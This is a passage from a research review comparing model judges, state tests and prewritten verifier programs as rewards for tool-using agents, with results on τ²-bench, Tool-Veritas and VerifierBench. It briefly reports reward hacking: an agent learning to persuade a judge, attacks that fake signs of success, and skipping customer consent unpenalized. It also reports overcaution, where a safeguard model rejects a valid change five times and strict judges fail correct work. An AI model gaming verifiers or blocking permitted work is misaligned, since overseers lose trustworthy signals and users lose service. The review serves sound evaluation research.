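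Wang and colleagues give an example of each kind of correction. In one rollout, a tool error misled the agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it. The later tool calls succeeded, so the trajectory looked fine, but the judge failed the rollout because the database report showed that the intended event hadn't changed. In another, the agent had to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. A program that expected a new record would have failed the rollout, but the judge passed it after concluding from the trajectory that the request had succeeded. The same reasoning could also pass a rollout in which a tool reports success but stores nothing.

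To test the design, Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with a judge that saw only the trajectory, with code alone, and with the combination. These are the scores on two outside benchmarks, next to those of the untrained models:

| Model size | Reward | Berkeley leaderboard | τ²-bench, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.9 | 15.8 |
| 4B | Judge only | 51.9 | 15.7 |
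| 4B | Code only | 55.7 | 14.9 |
| 4B | Combined | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.8 | 26.4 |
| 8B | Judge only | 55.5 | 26.4 |
| 8B | Code only | 60.0 | 29.6 |
| 8B | Combined | 65.9 | 33.5 |
| 14B | Untrained | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| 14B | Judge only | 65.4 | 31.0 |
| 14B | Code only | 65.0 | 29.5 |
| 14B | Combined | 70.2 | 39.0 |

The combined reward gave the best result at every model size. Training with either part alone lowered the 14B model's τ²-bench score by about 6 to 7 points.

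Some of the combined reward's gain over code alone may come from partial credit rather than from the judge's corrections. The code-only reward was 1 or 0, while the combined reward included the 0.1 for partly completed work, which can provide a signal even when no rollout succeeds. Giving the same 0.1 for partly completed work in the code-only reward would separate the two effects. The results also include no measure of how much training runs vary.

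The judge is cheap, at about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 rollouts. It is also fairly consistent. Wang and colleagues had three models each judge 100 trajectories five times. GPT-5.1 gave the same pass-or-fail verdict all five times on 90.8% of them, compared with 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.3% for Qwen3.5. They present this as evidence that the judge is reliable enough for training, but they measured only its consistency and didn't compare its verdicts with human ones.

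### State tests that a judge cannot overrule

In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built after auditing four others, a program checks the task's state assertions after each turn, and all of them must hold. A judge then assesses only what the state can't show, such as whether the agent confirmed its work clearly. A rollout that fails the state tests fails regardless of the judge's assessment, and the judge can also fail one that passed them.

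The design also gives an agent a limited chance to correct a failed tool call before the turn ends, so that the agent does not fail for a mistake it noticed and fixed. It records success after a correction separately from success at the first attempt.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran six models on 70 tasks and had experts read the trajectories. The verifier's verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), and the other 19 were all correct trajectories that the verifier rejected. A verifier that passed everything would have matched the experts in 365 cases (87%), because most of the trajectories were correct.

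The judge had almost no influence on this result. The state tests passed 348 rollouts and the whole system passed 346, so the judge rejected only two. At least 17 of the 19 errors therefore came from the state tests, and removing the judge would have changed the number of agreements by two at most. The experiment is good evidence for these state tests but provides little evidence on whether adding a restricted judge helps.

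The errors also affected some models more than others. The experts accepted 66 of 70 rollouts each from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, but Tool-Veritas passed all 66 of Sonnet's accepted rollouts and only 62 of MiniMax-M3's. A strict verifier can thus give two equally good agents different scores.

### Who should have the final say

The two teams distrust different components because they saw different failures. Wang and colleagues rely on 10,000 model-written verification functions, and most of their environments contain bugs. They argue that the state doesn't always show whether a task succeeded and that rigid code will reject correct work.

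Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark with a model judge, 23 times with the same setup, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The judge writes new grading criteria for each run, but the agent also acts differently each time, so the range can't be attributed to the judge alone. The average score was 69.4%. If each of the 95 tasks independently had that chance of success, the standard deviation between runs would be 4.7 points, compared with the actual 5.4.

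Deciding whether a model judge should be able to overrule a failed state test would require human labels for rollouts that fail the test but that the judge would pass after seeing the database comparison. If more than half of these rollouts are correct, letting the judge overrule the test makes the verdicts more accurate. The threshold should be higher in training, because an agent can learn to produce whatever persuades the judge, as one did with an early version of the Gaia2 verifier.

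Neither team has this evidence. Wang and colleagues have no human labels, and the judge in Tool-Veritas is never allowed to overrule a failed test. But the Tool-Veritas figures do show how selective a judge with that power would have to be. The state tests failed 72 rollouts, of which the experts considered 17 to 19 correct, so a judge that overruled every failure would be wrong about three times out of four.

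### Human labels on τ²-bench

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether a judge can do that. Im scored 2,160 rollouts by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini agents in the airline and shop domains of τ²-bench, comparing the benchmark's own score, model judges with and without the written policy, and a simple write check. The check passes a rollout if the agent made a write when the task called for one, or made none when it didn't, regardless of what the agent wrote.

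Two people, one of them Im, labelled 120 of the rollouts without seeing any evaluator's verdict. The percentages below are weighted to represent all 2,160 rollouts and concern whether the agent handled the request correctly. The last two columns are counts from the sample:

| Evaluator | Agrees with people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Forbidden writes passed | Fully correct rollouts failed |
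|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's own score | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 of 11 | 9 of 55 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 of 11 | 2 of 55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 38.5% | 1.1% | 10 of 11 | 1 of 55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0% | 11 of 11 | 0 of 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 6 of 11 | 11 of 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0% | 42.0% | 0 of 11 | 40 of 55 |
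| Passing everything | 56.8% | 43.2% | 0% | 11 of 11 | 0 of 55 |

The small judge did little better than one that passes everything. In one rollout, the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed the rollout. When Im ran the small judge twice on each of the 2,160 rollouts, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so its consistency was not evidence that it was accurate.

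The stronger judge was much better without the policy, but it still passed six of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct work. Adding the policy made this judge stricter but no better at telling good rollouts from bad ones.

The write check caught every forbidden write, but the way these cases were defined almost guaranteed that result. Im defined them as writes that the annotators considered wrong in tasks whose answer key contains no write, and the check uses the same fact from the answer key. The check is weaker at catching expected writes made with the wrong content or at the wrong time. It missed 29 of the 53 rollouts in which people judged the decision to write or not to write as wrong, and 25 of those 29 involved this kind of error.

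These results also allow a rough test of both ways of combining a judge with a state check. τ²-bench's score failed 1,007 of the 2,160 rollouts, and the small judge would have passed 929 of those. The human labels suggest that only about a quarter of the 1,007 failed rollouts were correct, a share similar to that in Tool-Veritas. Letting the judge overturn these failures would therefore have added about three wrong passes for every correct one. Letting it veto passes would have changed almost nothing, because it failed only 17 of the 1,153 rollouts that the score passed.

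This supports Vaghasiya and colleagues' rule for cases with a weak judge and a human-checked answer key. It doesn't refute Agent World Model, whose judge is stronger and also receives the database comparison, whereas Im's judges received only the conversation and the tool calls.

Human labels can't settle every question either. The two annotators agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 74% of rollouts, even after clarifying their criteria. Always answering "compliant" would have matched the final labels in 68.8% of cases, and every evaluator did worse than that.

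Im also tried having a model check each write and block bad ones before they reached the database. Without this safeguard, 11.1% of rollouts contained a forbidden write, and the safeguard didn't significantly reduce that rate. In one shop rollout, the model rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was pending. The status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, but the safeguard passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. A program could have read the status directly from the database.

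### Programs written before the attempt

Veritas, a system from Zhang and colleagues that appeared in November 2026, writes verifiers for tasks that have no answer key. It is unrelated to Tool-Veritas. On τ²-bench, a coding agent gets the task, the list of tools and the initial database, but not the reference actions or the airline's or bank's policy. The agent writes a program that later takes the messages from a rollout and the databases from before and after it, and returns pass or fail.

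The system adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- An evidence header lists what the program will be able to see when it grades. If a change in the database can show that the agent met a requirement, the database decides and the conversation can't overturn it.
- A library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking covers obligations that a task leaves unstated. The agent looks up the ones that apply.
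- Nine authoring principles stand in for the tests that a programmer would normally run. For example, each check should be as loose as possible while still separating correct work from incorrect work.

A banking task shows the header's effect. The agent has to verify a customer's identity and record the verification in the database. In one test rollout, the customer gave her date of birth but the agent never recorded the verification. The program from a plain coding agent passed the rollout because it found the date of birth in the conversation, while the program from Veritas failed it because the database record was missing.

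Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with τ²-bench's official verdicts using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. Veritas scored 0.79, while seven plain coding agents with the same underlying model scored between 0.16 and 0.73. If, for example, a third of the test rollouts were correct and a verifier passed a third of all rollouts, chance agreement would be 5/9. A κ of 0.79 would then mean agreement on about 91% of rollouts, and a κ of 0.16 would mean agreement on about 63%.

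Veritas's lead over the best plain agent, Claude Code, is uncertain. Two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.083, more than the 0.06 lead, and adding the three mechanisms to Claude Code lowered its score from 0.73 to 0.69. The evidence that the mechanisms matter within Veritas is stronger. Removing the library lowered κ to 0.47. Removing the principles lowered it to 0.25, because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct rollouts. However, the library's 77 airline rules come from other τ²-bench tasks, so a new service might benefit less. A designer who has the service's policy could also just give it to the agent.

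The test was also fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks whose official verifier caught every near-miss, which removed all the tasks where the agent should change nothing. Each task had at most three test rollouts: an agent's run, the same run without its last write, and an empty run, so the test hardly checks whether a program accepts different correct solutions.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, test exactly that. Three of them also worked on Veritas. Their benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden test cases, including several valid solutions per task, ordinary mistakes, and attacks that exploit gaps in the checks or fake signs of success. The main score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 0. The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. Four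 of them show the pattern:

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Score | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 0.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 3.7% |

Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. This bias was worst on tasks that depend on an environment's state, including those from τ²-bench and AppWorld, where the programs accepted only 27.7% of valid solutions on average. Zhang and colleagues found the same bias on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

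This makes the results on attacks easy to misread. The weakest model accepted only 3.7% of attacks, half the strongest model's rate, but it rejected almost four-fifths of valid solutions. On the state-based tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted no attacks but only 23.0% of valid solutions.

Most wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task. In a separate set of GPT-6 Astra's programs, about a third did this. One, for a banking task, had a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless lookup of past disputes. All nine valid solutions used the lookup, so the program rejected them all. The model had tried to test its program on a correct solution, but that solution didn't include the lookup, and the model used up its 20 allowed executions before the test could pass.

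Replaying a reference solution, as Rana and Ivanov did for ERP-Bench, would expose these programs. For tasks without a reference solution, a designer would first need a rollout that someone has confirmed is correct.

### Which errors each arrangement accepts

Giving the judge the final say reduces the damage from flawed test code, but it lets failed rollouts pass when the judge accepts a false claim. Training can make these errors more common because the agent writes part of what the judge reads. This arrangement makes the most sense when a model wrote the state tests and nobody has checked them. VerifierBench suggests that if such tests could veto rollouts, they would often reject most of the correct ones.

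Fixed state tests make the opposite tradeoff, rejecting some correct work to avoid passing bad work. Tool-Veritas passed no bad work in its experiment but failed 19 of 365 correct rollouts. A model judge that runs after the tests can catch bad explanations or skipped confirmations, but it can only add rejections. If the judge applies the policy as strictly as GPT-5.6 Sol did, its added rejections could soon outnumber the state tests' errors.

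An agent can't persuade a prewritten program to give it a pass, and the program grades without a model. But one mistaken assumption in the program affects every rollout of a task. In training, a program that rejects every rollout only wastes computing time, while one that rejects a single valid approach, such as using a harmless lookup, teaches the agent to avoid that approach.

When the judge and the state test disagree on a rollout, a trainer could leave it out of the update rather than choose between them, and send it to a person for review. The reviewer might find a faulty test that affects many other rollouts. This approach would lose some training signal, and it would work only if disagreements were rare. With Im's small judge, 44% of the rollouts would have needed review.

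## What agents trained on these rewards learn

A rising reward during training shows that an agent has learned to satisfy the verifier on its training tasks. Researchers test whether the skill carries over by running the agent on services with different tools, records and rules.

### Agent World Model on unfamiliar services

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on 3,315 tasks in 526 of their synthetic environments, which they hadn't tailored to any benchmark. They then tested the models on a repaired version of τ²-bench, the Berkeley leaderboard and MCP-Universe, where agents use real tool servers for jobs such as financial analysis.

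For comparison, they trained models on the same tasks with GPT-5 making up the tools' replies. They also tested the models that EnvScaler's developers had released in two sizes:

| Model size | Training | Berkeley leaderboard | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
| 4B | GPT-5 as simulator | 55.5 | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| 4B | EnvScaler | 54.1 | 29.0 | 4.5 |
| 4B | Agent World Model | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
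| 8B | None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| 8B | GPT-5 as simulator | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.1 |
| 8B | EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| 8B | Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| 14B | None | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| 14B | GPT-5 as simulator | 67.7 | 31.4 | 10.6 |
| 14B | Agent World Model | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

Agent World Model beat the untrained model in all nine comparisons, but some of the gains were small. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a set of 179 tasks, which would make the gains there one, eight and seven tasks.

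EnvScaler scored about six points higher on τ²-bench at both sizes. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's training tasks, which come from existing collections, may overlap with τ²-bench. That is plausible but unproven. Their own training also lacks the customer conversations that make up τ²-bench.

Training made the 8B model worse at refraining from tool calls when no tool fits the request. Its score in the leaderboard category that tests this fell from 76.4 to 70.8, while the other two sizes hardly changed. EnvScaler's 8B model scored 90.3. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to their format reward, which penalizes an agent that goes several turns without a successful call to one of the service's own tools. None of their training tasks called for a refusal, so nothing offset this pressure to call tools.

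### Better calls or better work

Most of the leaderboard gain came from simple requests. The 8B model's average on the two single-turn categories rose from 58.8 to 76.4, and its score on the tasks that need the fewest calls rose by 26.7 points. Its score on multi-turn tasks, which need the most calls, rose only from 43.9 to 45.0.

Part of the explanation is probably the way the test worked. Models had to reach every tool through a wrapper with two functions, one that lists a service's tools and one that calls a tool by name. Agent World Model's agents had practised with this wrapper, but the untrained and EnvScaler models hadn't. Xu and colleagues, who built EnvFactory, tested the same released models in their own setup, with very different results at 8B:

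| Training | Single-turn calls, Wang's test | Single-turn calls, Xu's test | τ²-bench, Wang's test | τ²-bench, Xu's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 84.3 | 26.4 | 32.3 |
| Agent World Model | 76.4 | 84.8 | 33.5 | 28.4 |
| EnvScaler | 32.8 | 84.7 | 39.4 | 34.3 |

In Xu's test, all three models score within half a point of each other on single-turn calls. Agent World Model's large gain and EnvScaler's sharp drop both disappear there, so they probably reflect how familiar each model is with the wrapper more than how well it chooses tools.

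Agent World Model also scores below the untrained model on τ²-bench in Xu's test, but the comparison may be unfair. Wang and colleagues trained their models with only the start of a conversation and the three latest turns visible. Their 4B model scored 22.6 on τ²-bench under that limit and 9.4 when it saw the full history.

A 4B model trained on full histories, in the same environments and with the same reward, gained almost nothing. It scored 55.4 on the leaderboard and 15.9 on τ²-bench, compared with 54.9 and 15.8 without training. Good environments and a careful reward can therefore produce little improvement if the training method doesn't suit them.

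Dong and colleagues tested the 8B models on seven newer benchmarks with longer, harder tasks. Agent World Model averaged 7.8, EnvScaler 8.4 and the untrained model 7.2. All three scored zero on AutomationBench, which tests office workflow automation. Dong and colleagues' own 8B model scored 32.3 there, so model size was not the obstacle, although that model had learned from the trajectories of a much larger one.

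### Gains in other systems

Five other systems trained agents in mock services with different kinds of reward. For one of them, *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained directly on all of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. They kept the state check but dropped the communication check because they found that it interfered with learning correct tool calls.

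The table shows each system's result on τ²-bench, or for ToolSpace on the bank in 𝜏³-Bench:

| System | Base model | Environments | Reward | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | Qwen3 8B | 526 | Model judge with database comparison | 33.5 | +7.0 |
| AutoForge | Qwen3 30B | 10 | State check | 71.0 | +23.3 |
| EnvFactory | Qwen3 8B | 85 | State and trajectory | 33.7 | +1.4 |
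| ToolVerse | Qwen3 8B | 422 | Coverage of reference calls | 32.4 | +4.5 |
| ToolSpace | Qwen3.6 35B | 804, of which 181 allow writes | Checks on state, steps and output | 42.3 | +33.0 |
| MUA-RL | Qwen3 32B | 2 | State check | 47.0 | – |

These gains don't show how the systems rank, because the teams used different base models and measured performance differently. On the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, the untrained Qwen3 8B scored 28.9 in the ToolVerse study, 41.3 in the EnvFactory study and 43.9 in the Agent World Model study. That 15-point spread is larger than any of the three systems' gains on those tasks.

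An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the customer without changing their trained AutoForge agent. The agent's telecom score rose from 76.3 to 90.4, because telecom customers have to operate a phone and a weaker model makes more mistakes.

MUA-RL trained its agent on the original retail and airline tasks, with 200 attempts at each task (25 passes of eight rollouts). τ²-bench keeps both domains but revises their tools and rules, so the agent's scores there are weak evidence of transfer. It scored 67.3 in retail and 45.4 in airline, but 28.3 in telecom, the only domain it hadn't trained on. Telecom is also harder for many models, so the gap doesn't directly measure memorization.

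Cai and colleagues class τ²-bench as similar to their training data. To test the model on less similar tasks, they used the Chinese version of ACEBench, which has unfamiliar tools and a different tool-calling format. Training improved the model's performance there too, even though all the training data was in English.

### Imitation and reward

Some of the gains in the table come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded trajectories before any reinforcement learning. Only Agent World Model and ToolVerse started with reinforcement learning.

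In ToolSpace, most of the improvement came from imitation. Training on 34,376 trajectories, mostly or entirely written by the larger model Kimi K3, raised the 35B model's average over seven benchmarks from 23.0 to 41.0. Reinforcement learning on 653 further tasks then raised it to 43.2. This stage raised the bank score from 34.0 to 42.3 but didn't change the scores on AutomationBench or on JobBench, a set of professional tasks. Dong and colleagues had chosen tasks that the model solved once or twice in 16 attempts, so that the attempts in a group would rarely all get the same reward.

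The checks still affected imitation learning, because Dong and colleagues kept only the trajectories that passed them. A verifier can therefore shape what an agent learns by filtering the training examples, even when it isn't used as a reward.

In EnvFactory, the gains were split more evenly between imitation and reinforcement learning. The 8B model's multi-turn leaderboard score rose from 41.3 to 46.5 with imitation, then to 49.0 with reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, it reached only 44.4, and its τ²-bench score fell from 32.3 to 29.1. The 4B model's τ²-bench score also fell slightly, but the 1.7B model's rose from 14.7 to 18.3. The same reward can thus help or hurt, depending on the model and its earlier training.

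### How many environments an agent needs

Wang and colleagues trained their 4B model on 10, 100 and 526 environments. Its scores fell sharply with 10, which they attribute to overfitting. Scores rose substantially with 100 and further with 526.

But fewer environments also meant fewer tasks. Ten environments contain at most 100 tasks, so a full-length run of 96 steps, with 64 tasks per step, would use each task about 60 times. With 3,315 tasks, the same run would use each one about twice. The fall could come from the repetition as much as from the lack of variety.

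Ten environments are sometimes enough. AutoForge's model improved with that many, but they contained 1,078 tasks in total, and the model was larger and had first been trained by imitation.

Zhou and colleagues tested more steps with ToolVerse's 8B model:

| Environments | Leaderboard, multi-turn | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9 | 27.9 |
| 100 | 35.0 | 27.3 |
| 200 | 35.8 | 27.6 |
| 300 | 36.0 | 32.1 |
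| 422 | 37.5 | 32.4 |

The first 100 environments produced most of the leaderboard gain but none of the gain on τ²-bench. Almost all of the τ²-bench gain came between 200 and 300 environments, possibly because that last hundred happened to include services more like those in τ²-bench. Repeating the training with the environments in a different random order would test this.

Xu and colleagues trained agents on 50, 75 and 85 environments and saw a smaller gain from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. They interpret this as diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten.

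ToolSpace offers better evidence that variety matters. A 35B model scored 8.2 on AutomationBench before training, 25.2 after training on a sixteenth of the trajectories, and 9.2 after training on the trajectories from a sixteenth of the environments. If the two training sets were about the same size, the difference came from the range of services. Both trained models learned by imitation, so the result may not hold for training on rewards.

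### What developers disclose

It is hard to tell how much frontier developers rely on such environments. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes a pipeline that creates thousands of executable environments for general agents, but DeepSeek released neither the pipeline nor the environments. Wang and colleagues say the same of a pipeline from Alibaba's Tongyi team, which used its environments for imitation learning.

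Companies that develop models publish some of the research in this area. AutoForge comes from Alibaba, and ToolVerse and MUA-RL come from Meituan. But an experiment on a small research model doesn't show what a company's main models were trained on. A model's high score on τ²-bench may reflect general skills or training on hundreds of simulated shops very similar to the benchmark's.

Outsiders can judge how closely the training resembled public tests only if the developer describes the training services and their verifiers, and explains how it removed tasks similar to those in the tests. Dong and colleagues, for example, excluded any collected trajectory whose task, sequence of calls or starting state overlapped with a test set. This filter removes copies of test tasks, but an agent can still train on a simulated bank similar to the one in the test.

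### Other explanations for the gains

AutoForge scored its agent with a state check and had GPT-4.1 play the customer in both training and testing. An agent that learned to file returns without waiting for Mei's "yes" would lose no reward in training and no points in testing. AutoForge's gain is therefore good evidence that its agent leaves the database in the right state more often, but not that it serves customers better in ways the database doesn't record.

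The agents have nonetheless learned more than how to satisfy one type of verifier. EnvFactory's 8B model improved from a 5.2% to a 13.8% pass rate on MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers and a model judge. ToolVerse's reward depends only on whether the agent made the reference calls, yet its agents improved on τ²-bench, which mostly scores the final state. An agent can therefore improve on a state-based test without a state-based reward.

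Scoring errors affect the airline results most. Agent World Model's 8B agent improved from 26.5% to 38.5% on the airline tasks, but an agent that does nothing scores 38% to 46%, depending on the version of the tasks. A weak agent can therefore gain many points just by making fewer wrong changes. The shop results are more convincing because an agent that does nothing passes few of the shop tasks. AutoForge's agent improved on them from 58.8% to 74.8%, and Agent World Model's 8B agent from 34.4% to 41.2%.

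Isolating the effect of the reward requires keeping the environments fixed, and two of Wang and colleagues' experiments come close to this. When the judge that set the reward saw only the trajectory, training in the real databases was no better overall than training with GPT-5's invented replies. The 14B model trained in the databases, for example, scored slightly lower on both the leaderboard and τ²-bench. The databases gave a consistent advantage only when the judge also received the comparison of their contents. This suggests that they helped mainly by providing evidence for the reward, rather than by supplying accurate replies.

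The evidence is still thin because the results don't show how much repeated training runs would differ. Xu and colleagues kept the environments fixed when they varied the weights given to state and trajectory, but they report that comparison only for the leaderboard. A stronger test would be to train several copies of one model in the same environments with different rewards, then have people judge how the copies perform on a service that none of them had seen.
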